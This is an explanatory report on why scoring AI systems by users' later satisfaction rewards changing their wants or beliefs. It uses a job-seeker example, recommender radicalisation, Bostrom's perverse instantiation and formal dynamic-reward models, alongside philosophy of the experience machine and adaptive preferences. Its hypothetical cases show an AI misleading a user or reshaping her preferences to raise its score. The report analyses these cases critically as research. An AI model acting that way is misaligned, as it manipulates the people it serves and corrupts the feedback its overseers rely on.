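# Incentives for AI systems to change the preferences of the people they serve

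## How scoring an AI by later satisfaction rewards changing what people want

Developers often judge an AI system by how people respond to it. Video sites count clicks and viewing time, and chatbot companies collect ratings of answers. Developers then adjust the system to raise those numbers. Often the numbers rise because the system has become better at giving people what they want. But a person's response depends on what she received and also on what she wants and believes by the time she responds. An AI system can affect both, so it can raise its score either by serving her better or by changing what she wants or believes.

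### Basic terms

The *principal* is the person or group that an AI system is meant to serve, usually the user if the system is a product. The *objective* is the quantity that training or planning maximizes. It is very often the sum of the numbers that a *reward function* assigns to each step of the system's behaviour. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, so training is a search for a policy with a large total reward.

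The incentive to change what people want also depends on the system's *optimisation horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards it takes into account. A system with a horizon of one step is *myopic*. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system, the software that picks which posts or videos a user sees. It cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a capable one could move a user towards addiction gradually over many steps.

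The last term is the person's *cognitive state*, written θ. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for everything in a person that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Standard methods work with one fixed reward function, as if θ never changed. In the dynamic-reward models that the paper proposes, each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can give the same event a high reward in one state and a low reward in another. The instruction "maximise her reward" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which state's reward function to use.

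### One formula, two ways to raise it

Let a be an action the system can take, x(a) the outcome it produces in the world, and θ(a) the cognitive state in which it leaves the person. If she scores the result afterwards, the objective is

u(x(a), θ(a)).

The action appears twice. It can raise the score by improving x or by shifting θ towards a state that scores the same x more generously. Now let θ₀ be her state before the system did anything. The objective

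u(x(a), θ₀)

fixes the evaluator at the start, and a change in her wants or beliefs no longer earns anything by itself.

A little algebra shows how the two routes mix. Let n stand for doing nothing, and suppose for simplicity that she would then have stayed at θ₀. The gain from an action, compared with doing nothing, is

u(x(a), θ(a)) − u(x(n), θ₀) = [u(x(a), θ₀) − u(x(n), θ₀)] + [u(x(a), θ(a)) − u(x(a), θ₀)].

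The first bracket is the improvement in her situation, judged by her original preferences. The second is the extra score that comes from changing those preferences. The objective includes only their sum, so a point gained in either bracket counts the same.

In an invented example, a woman rates her job 3 out of 10 and asks an AI assistant to help her find a better one. The assistant could find her a job she rates 6, persuade her to be content with her present job so that she rates it 9, or mislead her about the labour market so that she thinks her present job is unusually good and rates it 8.

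| Action | Outcome | Score by u(x(a), θ₀) | Score by u(x(a), θ(a)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a new job | New job | 6 | 6 |
| Talk her into contentment | Present job | 3 | 9 |
| Mislead her about the market | Present job | 3 | 8 |

Suppose a woman asks an AI to find her a job, and the AI can find one, mislead her, or talk her into being content. If she scores the result afterwards, talking her into being content scores highest. If that action is ruled out, misleading her scores highest, and finding the job comes last. If the result is instead scored by the preferences she had at the start, finding the job scores 6 and the next best action scores 3.

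Of the two wrong actions, making her content changes her desires, so that she minds her situation less without having any false beliefs about the job or the market. Misleading her changes her beliefs instead: she wants the same things from work as before, and wrongly thinks she has them. A ban on false statements would therefore stop the AI from misleading her, which scores 8, but not from making her content, which scores 9.

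θ₀ may not be the right standard, because her state at the start includes her mistakes. If she had come to the assistant with an unrealistic idea of what she could earn, the second formula would keep scoring every offer by that idea. This drawback, holding a person to the preferences she had when the system learned them, is known as lock-in.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give the argument a formal counterpart. They draw a decision problem as a diagram, with an arrow wherever one variable affects another. In their recommender example, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks that make up the score. Roughly, the system has an incentive to control a variable if it could change its score by choosing its effect on that variable separately from all its other effects. They prove that a diagram admits such an incentive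 exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score. The recommender example has such a chain, from posts through opinions to clicks. Designers can break it by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, which is equivalent to replacing θ(a) with θ₀. Everitt and colleagues warn that this fails if the model has absorbed the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

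The theorem shows that a chain of arrows in the diagram makes the incentive possible, but whether it exists and how strong it is depend on the numerical values in the model. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), says the incentive requires that the content influence the user's opinion and that the changed opinion influence the objective. According to the paper, designers can do little about the first condition, so they should intervene on the objective.

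Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a broader definition of "influence incentive", which this report follows from here on. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective changes the course of the person's cognitive state, compared with the course it would have taken had the system done nothing (the *no-action baseline*). Everitt and colleagues count only changes that help the score. An influence incentive in the broad sense is therefore not proof of anything sinister. In the job example, if the person makes friends at her new job and picks up new ambitions, even the fixed formula u(x(a), θ₀) has an influence incentive by the broader definition, because the best action changes her, but not by the narrower one, because the change doesn't raise the score.

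### Asking the person afterwards

An obvious reply is that the assistant should do what she meant, and she plainly did not mean "make me stop minding". Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes this as the ability to produce better plans using an explicit model of what the user wants or believes. If the system plans using a model of what she wanted when she made the request, its objective has the fixed form u(x(a), θ₀), with an estimate in place of θ₀.

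But somebody has to check whether the system did what she meant, and the easy way is to ask her. Her answer depends on what happened and on what she now thinks she meant, so it again measures u(x(a), θ(a)). The woman whom the assistant persuaded may sincerely say that she had really wanted to stop fretting about work. The woman whom it misled will say that it surveyed the market for her, as she had asked. Both give it the top score. If developers use such answers to train the model of what she meant, her later judgment again affects how the system is scored.

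In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, people compare answers that a model has already produced, and the model is trained to favour the answers they prefer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues liken this to scoring a whole course of events by the person's state at the end, because people make the comparisons afterwards. The analogy is loose, since the rater is often a paid annotator and judges the answer soon after it is produced.

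Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a stranger version of the same difficulty. It imagines a device, explicitly not an AI, that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user wants his mother out of a burning building, so he specifies that she end up far from the building's centre. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it strongly avoids any future in which he presses it. The building explodes and throws his mother clear. He reaches for the button, but a falling beam kills him before he can press it, so the outcome still meets the device's criteria. In this case removing the evaluator produces a good score, and asking for evaluations afterwards cannot detect that.

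### Where the worry came from

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the general problem "perverse instantiation", meaning that an AI satisfies its goal by means that its designers did not foresee and would not accept. For example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. A commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes the fixes Bostrom considers. If the designers forbid direct interference with the face, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls it. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it puts electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres. In this last case, nothing in the person's life has improved, but her state has changed so that she feels wonderful about it. In the algebra above, the first bracket is zero and the whole gain comes from the second.

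*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains that a machine that clever would know what its designers had meant, but its goal would still be to make people smile, not to do what the designers meant when they set the goal. In the terms used here, perfect knowledge of θ₀ is no protection if θ₀ does not appear in the objective. Bostrom's cases are thought experiments about a machine far more capable than anything that existed in 2014. They concern what a goal would favour and don't establish what any actual system does.

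Stuart Russell applied this worry to products that people already used. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers the algorithms that choose content on social media, which are typically designed to maximise clicks. He argues that the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and that the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind to increase its own reward. He lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

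The idea that recommender algorithms push people towards extreme views to make them more predictable is best read as a hypothesis. It depends on four assumptions: predictable users click more, people with extreme views are more predictable, the algorithm can move people towards such views, and the algorithm learns in training that doing so increases clicks. A reader who asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted the idea in principle for a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubted that it described current ones. The reader thought that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in noise or be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. The reader also pointed out that introducing someone to a new channel can raise clicks without changing what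 she wants, because she then clicks on the channel's later videos.

Someone replying in the same discussion guessed that training would select a system that showed no less extreme content even if such content did nothing to make people predictable, since it also gets clicks in the short term. If that is right, a recommender could show people extreme material, and even change their politics, without that change being part of the reason training produced the recommender.

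Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a wider mechanism than Russell's. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because stronger tastes produce more engagement (measured use, such as clicks and viewing time). A system that plans for long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to push people towards those preferences. The usual engagement metrics don't account for preference change, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well if she stayed engaged. However, the same researchers wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. Simulations and field experiments have tested parts of the hypothesis.

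### Four separate claims

Russell's passage goes in a few sentences from what an objective favours to the fate of European democracy. It contains at least four claims: that the objective rewards influencing people, that the system can influence them, that the trained system does influence them, and that they are worse off as a result. Any of the first three can be true even if the next one is false, and each needs different evidence.

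Thought experiments and proofs can show whether an objective rewards influence in a given model, and so can simulations in which the researcher specifies how people change. But these methods cannot supply the numbers that go into the model. In the job example, the 9 is assumed. If the assistant could achieve at most a 5 by talking, finding the job would score higher under both formulas once misleading her was ruled out. Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, because doing so would be impossible or not worth the effort.

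Whether an AI system can change what people want has to be tested on people. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments that randomly assign some participants to talk with a chatbot and compare their views or choices with those of a control group. If the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, as they may do, a positive result shows that the system can shift people when told to. It doesn't show whether training for approval would have led the system to try.

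A trained system may not do what its objective rewards. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list limited data, too little training, low capacity, and training that settles on a good but not optimal policy as possible reasons. Training experiments test this most directly, since researchers can reward a model for approval and watch what it learns. Field experiments and usage records show what deployed systems do. Influence on users also doesn't prove that the objective rewarded it. Language models can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text, without any reward for influence. In a simulated recommender described in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Tracing an influence to the objective requires comparing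 systems that differ in the objective and in little else.

Judging whether people are worse off requires a standard other than their ratings, because the ratings are in dispute. The 6 and the 9 in the example come from different states of mind and may not lie on a common scale. Under one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Comparing her with how she was at the start is not enough, since people also change without being manipulated, and many changes do them good. A news recommender that corrects a false belief, for example, also changes its reader. Measures of accuracy, health or later conduct can help, and so can telling people the truth and asking them again. If the misled woman learns what the market is really like and her 8 falls back to a 3, that is good evidence that the 8 was worth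 little. This test doesn't help with the contented woman, who already knows everything relevant and means her 9. A wise friend might have persuaded her in the same way, but for better reasons, whereas the system did it because it scored higher than finding her a job.

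## Thought experiments about satisfied people whose wants or beliefs were changed

In the job example, the woman ends up satisfied with a job she had wanted to leave, whether the assistant misleads her about the job market or persuades her to be content. Philosophers argued about people in her position long before chatbots existed, mostly using invented cases. The most famous case is about false beliefs.

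### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, when she is actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. She picks her experiences from a large library and comes out every two years to pick more, but while she is inside she does not know she is in the tank. Anybody else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick thinks that people who imagine choosing whether to plug in for life will realise that they would refuse.

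Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. First, people want to do things, and often they want the experience of doing something only because they want to do it. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. Third, the machine confines them to a world that other people made up. He also imagines further machines to fix these faults. A transformation machine turns a person into whatever sort of person she wants to be, and a result machine produces in the world any result she would have produced. He finds these disturbing as well, because they live people's lives for them.

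Nozick's target is any theory on which how well a life goes for someone depends only on how good it feels from the inside. The best known is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. The case doesn't prove such theories false, because reality might matter to most people without being good for them. Similarly, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone ought to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that many people care about reality for its own sake because it has value. On this reading, the argument depends heavily on why people refuse the machine, which researchers can investigate.

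In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick describes a man deceived by the people around him rather than by a machine. He takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He will never find out, and on a questionnaire he would give his life the highest rating. Nozick observes that few parents would wish such a life on a child, however pleasant it felt. The man wants his children's love, not just the belief that he has it. He is closer to the misled woman than the person in the tank is, since he never chose the deception.

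The man in this story and the person in the tank have false beliefs, but their desires haven't changed. The would-be novelist in the tank still wants to write a great novel, and she hasn't written one. So someone who thinks a good life consists in actually getting what one wants can agree with Nozick about the machine. Nozick goes further and holds that connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", so it would still matter for the minority who would happily plug in.

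The contented woman's case is different because her wants have shifted to fit her present job, and she really does have that job. Her situation therefore satisfies the principle that people should get what they want. Even the transformation machine example doesn't cover her case, because that machine changes people to suit the wishes they already have, and her wishes themselves were changed to suit her circumstances.

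### What people choose when researchers ask them

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because of *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the story. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation, and to say whether they would unplug. About 24 students answered each version. When they were told nothing about their life outside, 46 per cent said they would stay in the machine. When they were told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent said they would stay, and when they were told they were in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent did. In a further version, which stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent said they would stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025),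 De Brigard still defends the status quo explanation and adds risk aversion as another possible cause of the refusals.

The groups were so small that one student's answer moved a result by about four percentage points. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the reversal also introduces a bias in the other direction, because the machine is now the status quo. The philosopher Basil Smith offered a different reading in 2011, that someone who unplugs loses everyone she knows and can reasonably want to keep them. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues more generally that a preference for existing things of value can be fully rational. If so, attachment to the status quo could explain the refusals without discrediting them.

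Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, first gave Nozick's own wording to 79 first-year students in New Zealand. Of these, 66 preferred reality and 13, or 16 per cent, would have plugged into the machine. By Weijers's count, about a third of those who refused had rejected something the story stipulates, for example by doubting that the machine would work. He attributed a further 10 per cent of refusals to overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the 10 per cent figure because it includes people who called the machine unnatural, and artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

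Weijers then tried to remove the distortions from the scenario. In the new version, a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55 per cent of about 80 students chose the machine. In an earlier run in 2011, with slightly different wording, 60 per cent of 124 students chose it.

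That is roughly 40 points more than for Nozick's story, but status quo bias accounts for only part of the difference. According to Weijers's conference slides, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), 16 of the points appeared when he cleaned up the story, 12 when students chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and 12 when Boris had already lived half his life in the machine. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the preference for the familiar, so the bias could account for as many as 24 points. Expertise doesn't seem to help much. When Guido Löhr tested professional philosophers in 2018, their answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

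The later studies show that people's answers depend heavily on what else they would give up. In the 2019 slides, Weijers reports that 42 per cent of 140 American online respondents would accept a place in a machine. Another 101 respondents read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of this group would accept. He concludes that people matter more than reality. But the second story also makes life outside lonelier and presumably less happy, so respondents may have been influenced by the prospect of misery as well as the loss of their friends.

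In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, only 29 per cent of people chose the machine, but 53 per cent would take an "experience pill". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating these as the same case, since the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. The pill is therefore closer to the case of the contented woman, though it adds pleasure without changing what anyone wants. The result suggests that people object less to getting a good mood from a pill than to living in a false world.

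### What survives of Nozick's argument

In the Boris story, the machine offers a much happier life than reality, so someone who cares about both happiness and reality could choose it. To remove this difference, Rowland told 81 online respondents that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 (90 per cent) chose the real life for him. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

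The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because Rowland didn't let respondents answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. This objection is weaker than it seems, because if respondents had thought the choice made no difference, they should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and they didn't. Rowland also read the explanations, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

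A more serious limitation is that a choice between otherwise equal lives cannot show how much reality matters. Even someone who is nearly certain that hedonism is true has a reason to pick the real life, because she gives up nothing by doing so and hedonism might be false. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments also affect people's answers, since a person who really writes novels and makes discoveries does some good in the world that her double in the tank does not. Respondents may prefer her life for that reason, even though the question was only about what is good for her.

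Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists have used the experiments to claim that there is no widespread intuition against their view. They are right that the original refusals are poor evidence that reality matters above all else, since many people will give it up for enough happiness or to keep their friends. But Nozick's argument only requires that reality matter to some degree. If it does, two people can be equally satisfied while one has the better life, and a measure of satisfaction won't capture the difference. Rowland's result supports that much, but not the stronger claim that a deceived person is always worse off overall.

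### Contentment with too little

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asks why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if the society has already shaped those wants. He focuses on *adaptive preferences*, which shift to fit what a person can get, without her intending or noticing the change. The fox changes a belief about how the grapes taste, but in the cases that trouble Elster, the person loses the want itself. She may see her options accurately and no longer care about the ones she lacks.

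Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate changes in what one wants, which he calls character planning, and from changes that come from learning. A Stoic who sets out to want less is engaged in character planning. A person who has lived in both the country and the city and comes to prefer the city has learned something. She won't go back to preferring the country just because she can no longer live in town, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change. Elster also argues that rulers may benefit when the poor are resigned to their poverty, but that this doesn't show the rulers caused the resignation, since people can become resigned on their own.

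The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used such cases to argue against measuring welfare by happiness. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he describes beggars, landless labourers and dominated wives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could hardly go on living otherwise. Their deprivation looks slight if it is measured by their happiness. Elsewhere Sen discusses a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, although Sen thought the widows were, if anything, more deprived.

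Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They expressed no anger about this until a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation. Then they began to complain and to press local officials for better services. If judged by the women's satisfaction at that point, the programme would have counted as a failure. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that contentment is the wrong standard and propose looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read and get enough to eat.

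Reports of contentment are not always evidence that a person's wants have changed. A woman may say that she is content because complaining is dangerous, or because she has compared several bad options and settled for the least bad.

Adaptation is not always a misfortune. Nussbaum herself remarks that children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off without it. Donald Bruckner builds a general defence on this point in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. On his account, whether such a preference is bad depends on the person's own appraisal of it. If she endorses it on reflection, it is no worse for having formed because her options were limited.

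### If she endorses the result

Suppose the contented woman knows how she came to be content, has thought it over, and is glad. It is hard to see who has grounds for complaint. Her former self is no longer there to object, and an outsider who insists she has been wronged is putting his judgment of her life above her own. Nozick's deceived man can't defend his contentment this way, because he endorses a life in which his children love him, and they don't. He would presumably withdraw that endorsement if he learned the truth.

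The difficulty is that whoever changed the contented woman's wants may have produced her approval along with them. Her approval is evidence that the change was good for her only to the extent that she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. An observer who wants to know how strong the evidence is can look at the ratio

P(she approves | the change was good for her) / P(she approves | the change was bad for her).

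If a pill's only effect were to make people glad they took it, everyone who took it would approve, whether or not it was good for them. Approval would be equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it would be no evidence that the pill was good for them.

Some endorsements should count even when the intervention helped to produce them. Education gives people many of the standards by which they later judge their education. A depressed patient may see no point in treatment until it has worked. If approval never counted when the process had shaped it, nobody could say that school or therapy had done them good. Unlike people who take the pill, people who go through school or therapy sometimes reject it. Some graduates decide that their teachers misled them, and may use what they learned in class to argue it. Some patients conclude that therapy was a waste of time. Because they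 are free to say so, the approval of other graduates and patients carries some weight.

Several philosophers have tried to specify which processes produce endorsements that count. Ronald Dworkin, in *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. But he did not count an endorsement if the means of securing it had damaged her ability to reflect on whether the change was good.

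In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a dean admires Ann, a philosopher who works all hours because she loves it, and wishes the gifted but easygoing Beth were more like her. Brainwashers remake Beth's values overnight to match Ann's. The next day Beth endorses her new life as sincerely as Ann endorses hers. Mele thinks Ann governs herself in this respect and Beth doesn't, and since the two women now have the same values, the difference must lie in how they got them.

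John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991, which asks roughly whether the person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it as it happened. Beth presumably would have resisted, while many students and patients wouldn't. The test works less well for slow persuasion, because partway through, the woman in the job example may already have lost some of the wants that would have made her resist. It would be safer to ask her at the start whether she would accept help in becoming content. A patient who consents to therapy has answered a similar question, but a child starting school has not. Other philosophers ask what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, an idea also used in some proposed objectives for AI systems.

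Elster suggests a more practical check. If a person wants something and is free to have it or do without it, she can't want it merely because she has no alternative. Someone could offer the contented woman the better job. If she takes it, her contentment was probably sour grapes. If she turns it down, lack of options doesn't explain her contentment, but persuasion still might.

So her sincere approval has some force, but the example leaves out the facts that determine how much. If the assistant gave her the case for leaving as well as for staying, and she could have rejected either, an outsider has little standing to overrule her. If it would have kept trying arguments until one worked, her final approval mainly shows that it succeeded.

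### Which of her selves should decide?

Both the woman who wanted to leave and the woman who is happy to stay have a point of view on the choice, and so far one or the other has had to prevail. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) tries to give weight to both. He treats a person whose values change over time as something like a group making a decision together. For each option, the person takes a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. He doesn't think rationality dictates a single set of weights. Even past selves can have some claim, for instance because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

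The job example shows how much depends on the weights. Leave aside the option of misleading her, and let w be the weight on the woman as she was when she asked for help, with the remaining 1 − w going to her later self. Finding her a new job scores 6 from both points of view. Talking her into contentment scores 3 from the first and 9 from the second, so its average is

3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.

This is less than 6 only if w is greater than one half. If she gives equal weight to every year of her life and will be content for the next 20, those years will far outweigh the time when she wanted to leave. Pettigrew also has to argue that a person can put her different selves' scores on a common scale, because his method requires one.

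His theory is meant for someone making her own decision. If another party applies it to her, that party can choose which future self she will have and then count that self's preferences in favour of the change. Averaging therefore reduces the reward for changing her wants, but removes it only if all the weight goes to the self that existed before the change. Giving that self all the weight also has drawbacks, as Derek Parfit's case of a man who no longer wants to be a poet shows.

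In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts that a person can always assign values to the outcomes of a choice. A person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and some also change what she cares about most. Paul's main real example is having a first child, and her most vivid invented one is becoming a vampire. In that example, a person's friends have all become vampires, and they tell her that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it. They may be sincere, but they are judging with vampires' tastes, so she can't tell from their enthusiasm how good it would be by her current standards.

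Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice should stop trying to predict how satisfied she will be and ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become. Learning to be content with a job is a milder change than becoming a vampire, and most people have some idea of what it is like to stop minding something. The woman could reasonably decide to try it. But wanting to find out who she will become is a reason for her to choose the change, not for someone else to make it without asking her.

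## Proofs in models where a person's preferences can change

In the job example, the assistant acts once and the woman gives one score. Most products deal with a person many times, and what the person wants can change in between. Carroll and colleagues introduce their 2024 paper on changing reward functions with the case of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against something she asked for. They then build a mathematical model to work out exactly what a system would do if it maximised a given objective perfectly. The results apply to real people only to the extent that they resemble the model.

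### A model in which wants can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state s, and the system takes an action a. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′ based only on s and a, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns the step a numerical reward. The best policy has the largest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the optimisation horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

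The *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* of Carroll and colleagues has five parts:

- a set of states s, which describe the world outside the person, such as the videos on her screen;
- a set of cognitive states θ, which describe the person;
- a set of actions a that the system can take;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that an action leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′;
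- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each θ, which gives the score she would put on a step if she were in that cognitive state.

The transition rule allows for influence, since an action that changes the world can also change the person. Each θ assigns a score to every possible step, including steps the person would experience under a different θ. For example, while Alice is worried about her health, she can give a low score to a meal she will later want.

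An ordinary Markov decision process could hold the same information if the modeller included θ in the state. But the modeller would still have to decide how θ affects the score. The natural choice is to score each step by the person's θ at that moment, which already assumes an answer about which of her wants should count. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once somebody has chosen an objective for the whole course of events, an ordinary process whose states record the full history has exactly the same best policies. So their model can't express anything that the standard one can't. It is useful because anyone who writes down an objective in it has to say whose wants count.

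### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has a single state, two cognitive states and two actions. At each step, a recommender either shows Bob conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his original self at the next step, whatever he was before. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

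| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Scored by altered Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the recommender never to show him conspiracy theories, even when he has come to believe them, while altered Bob wants it always to show them, even when he has stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the reward function of every cognitive state that the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original and altered reward functions favor opposite policies, so choosing an objective means favoring one set of preferences over the other.

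Three objectives cover the simplest choices. Each adds up the scores of all the steps from t = 0 to H − 1, and they differ only in which cognitive state does the scoring:

- *real-time reward*: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), where the person's state at each step scores that step;
- *final reward*: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), where her state at the end scores every step;
- *initial reward*: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), where her state at the start scores every step.

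The paper compares five others, some of which limit or forbid influence. In the formulas for the job example, u(x(a), θ(a)) is final reward and u(x(a), θ₀) is initial reward. Real-time reward differs from initial reward only when there is more than one step, because at the first step the person's current state is also her initial one.

Suppose Bob starts as his original self and the recommender maximises real-time reward. With a horizon of 1, leaving him alone scores 10 and showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100, because original Bob does the scoring. With a horizon of 2, leaving him alone twice scores 20, while showing him the theory twice scores −100 from original Bob and then +100 from altered Bob, a total of 0. With a horizon of 3, showing him the theory every time adds another +100, for a total of 100, while leaving him alone throughout scores 30. The best plan that mixes the two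 actions totals 10.

Over H steps, the recommender gets 10H points if it leaves Bob alone and 100(H − 2) if it shows him conspiracy theories throughout. The second total is larger when H is at least 3, because the recommender loses 100 points only once, when original Bob objects, and gains 100 from altered Bob at every later step.

Under final reward, the recommender doesn't even have to accept that loss. If it shows Bob a conspiracy theory at the last step, the theory alters him, and the altered Bob then scores every step, including the one that altered him. The table compares the two plans under both objectives.

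| Horizon | Real-time: leave alone | Real-time: show | Final: leave alone | Final: show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

So under final reward, the recommender has an incentive to influence Bob even at a horizon of 1, and shortening the horizon cannot remove that incentive. In this case the recommender also chooses which preferences Bob will have when he looks back, which is a problem for the argument, often made for final reward, that hindsight is wiser.

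In the paper's notation, the condition for an influence incentive is that

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

for every policy π* that is best by that objective. Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and each side is the probability of the whole sequence of cognitive states that the person passes through. The word "every" matters. If a policy that leaves the person's development as it was ties for best, the objective has no influence incentive, though a system trained on it might still influence her.

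### What goes wrong when the original wants decide

Under initial reward, every step is scored by Bob's original preferences, even after his preferences change. Those preferences assign 10 to each step at which the recommender leaves him alone and −100 to each conspiracy theory it shows him, so the best policy over any horizon is never to show him one.

Now suppose that Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers recorded his preferences. The initial Bob is then altered Bob, so his scores of 100 for conspiracy theories and −100 for being left alone apply at every step. The best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If the recommender left him alone, he would stop being a conspiracy theorist after one step, so the objective has an influence incentive even though the influence keeps him as he is. If he stopped being one by chance, the best policy would be to show him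 conspiracy theories again to turn him back, although he would now object.

This is lock-in, a term from discussions of whole societies that might use powerful AI to fix their values permanently. Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person over a single course of interaction with a system. In their more realistic example, developers learn a personal reward function from a man at the start of his therapy, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. They then use it to score the long simulated conversations on which they train a therapy chatbot. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would soon have come to question them. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because if the chatbot has kept him to his old views, he will repeat them.

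An AI system that optimizes initial reward can also push a person away from the wants that reward is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man wants more than anything to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he was living as a poet, he would dislike it. When policies are scored by his initial wants, the best one is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores each day −10. The best policy would be the same even if he scored each day −1,000, because the objective doesn't count the scores he gives as a poet.

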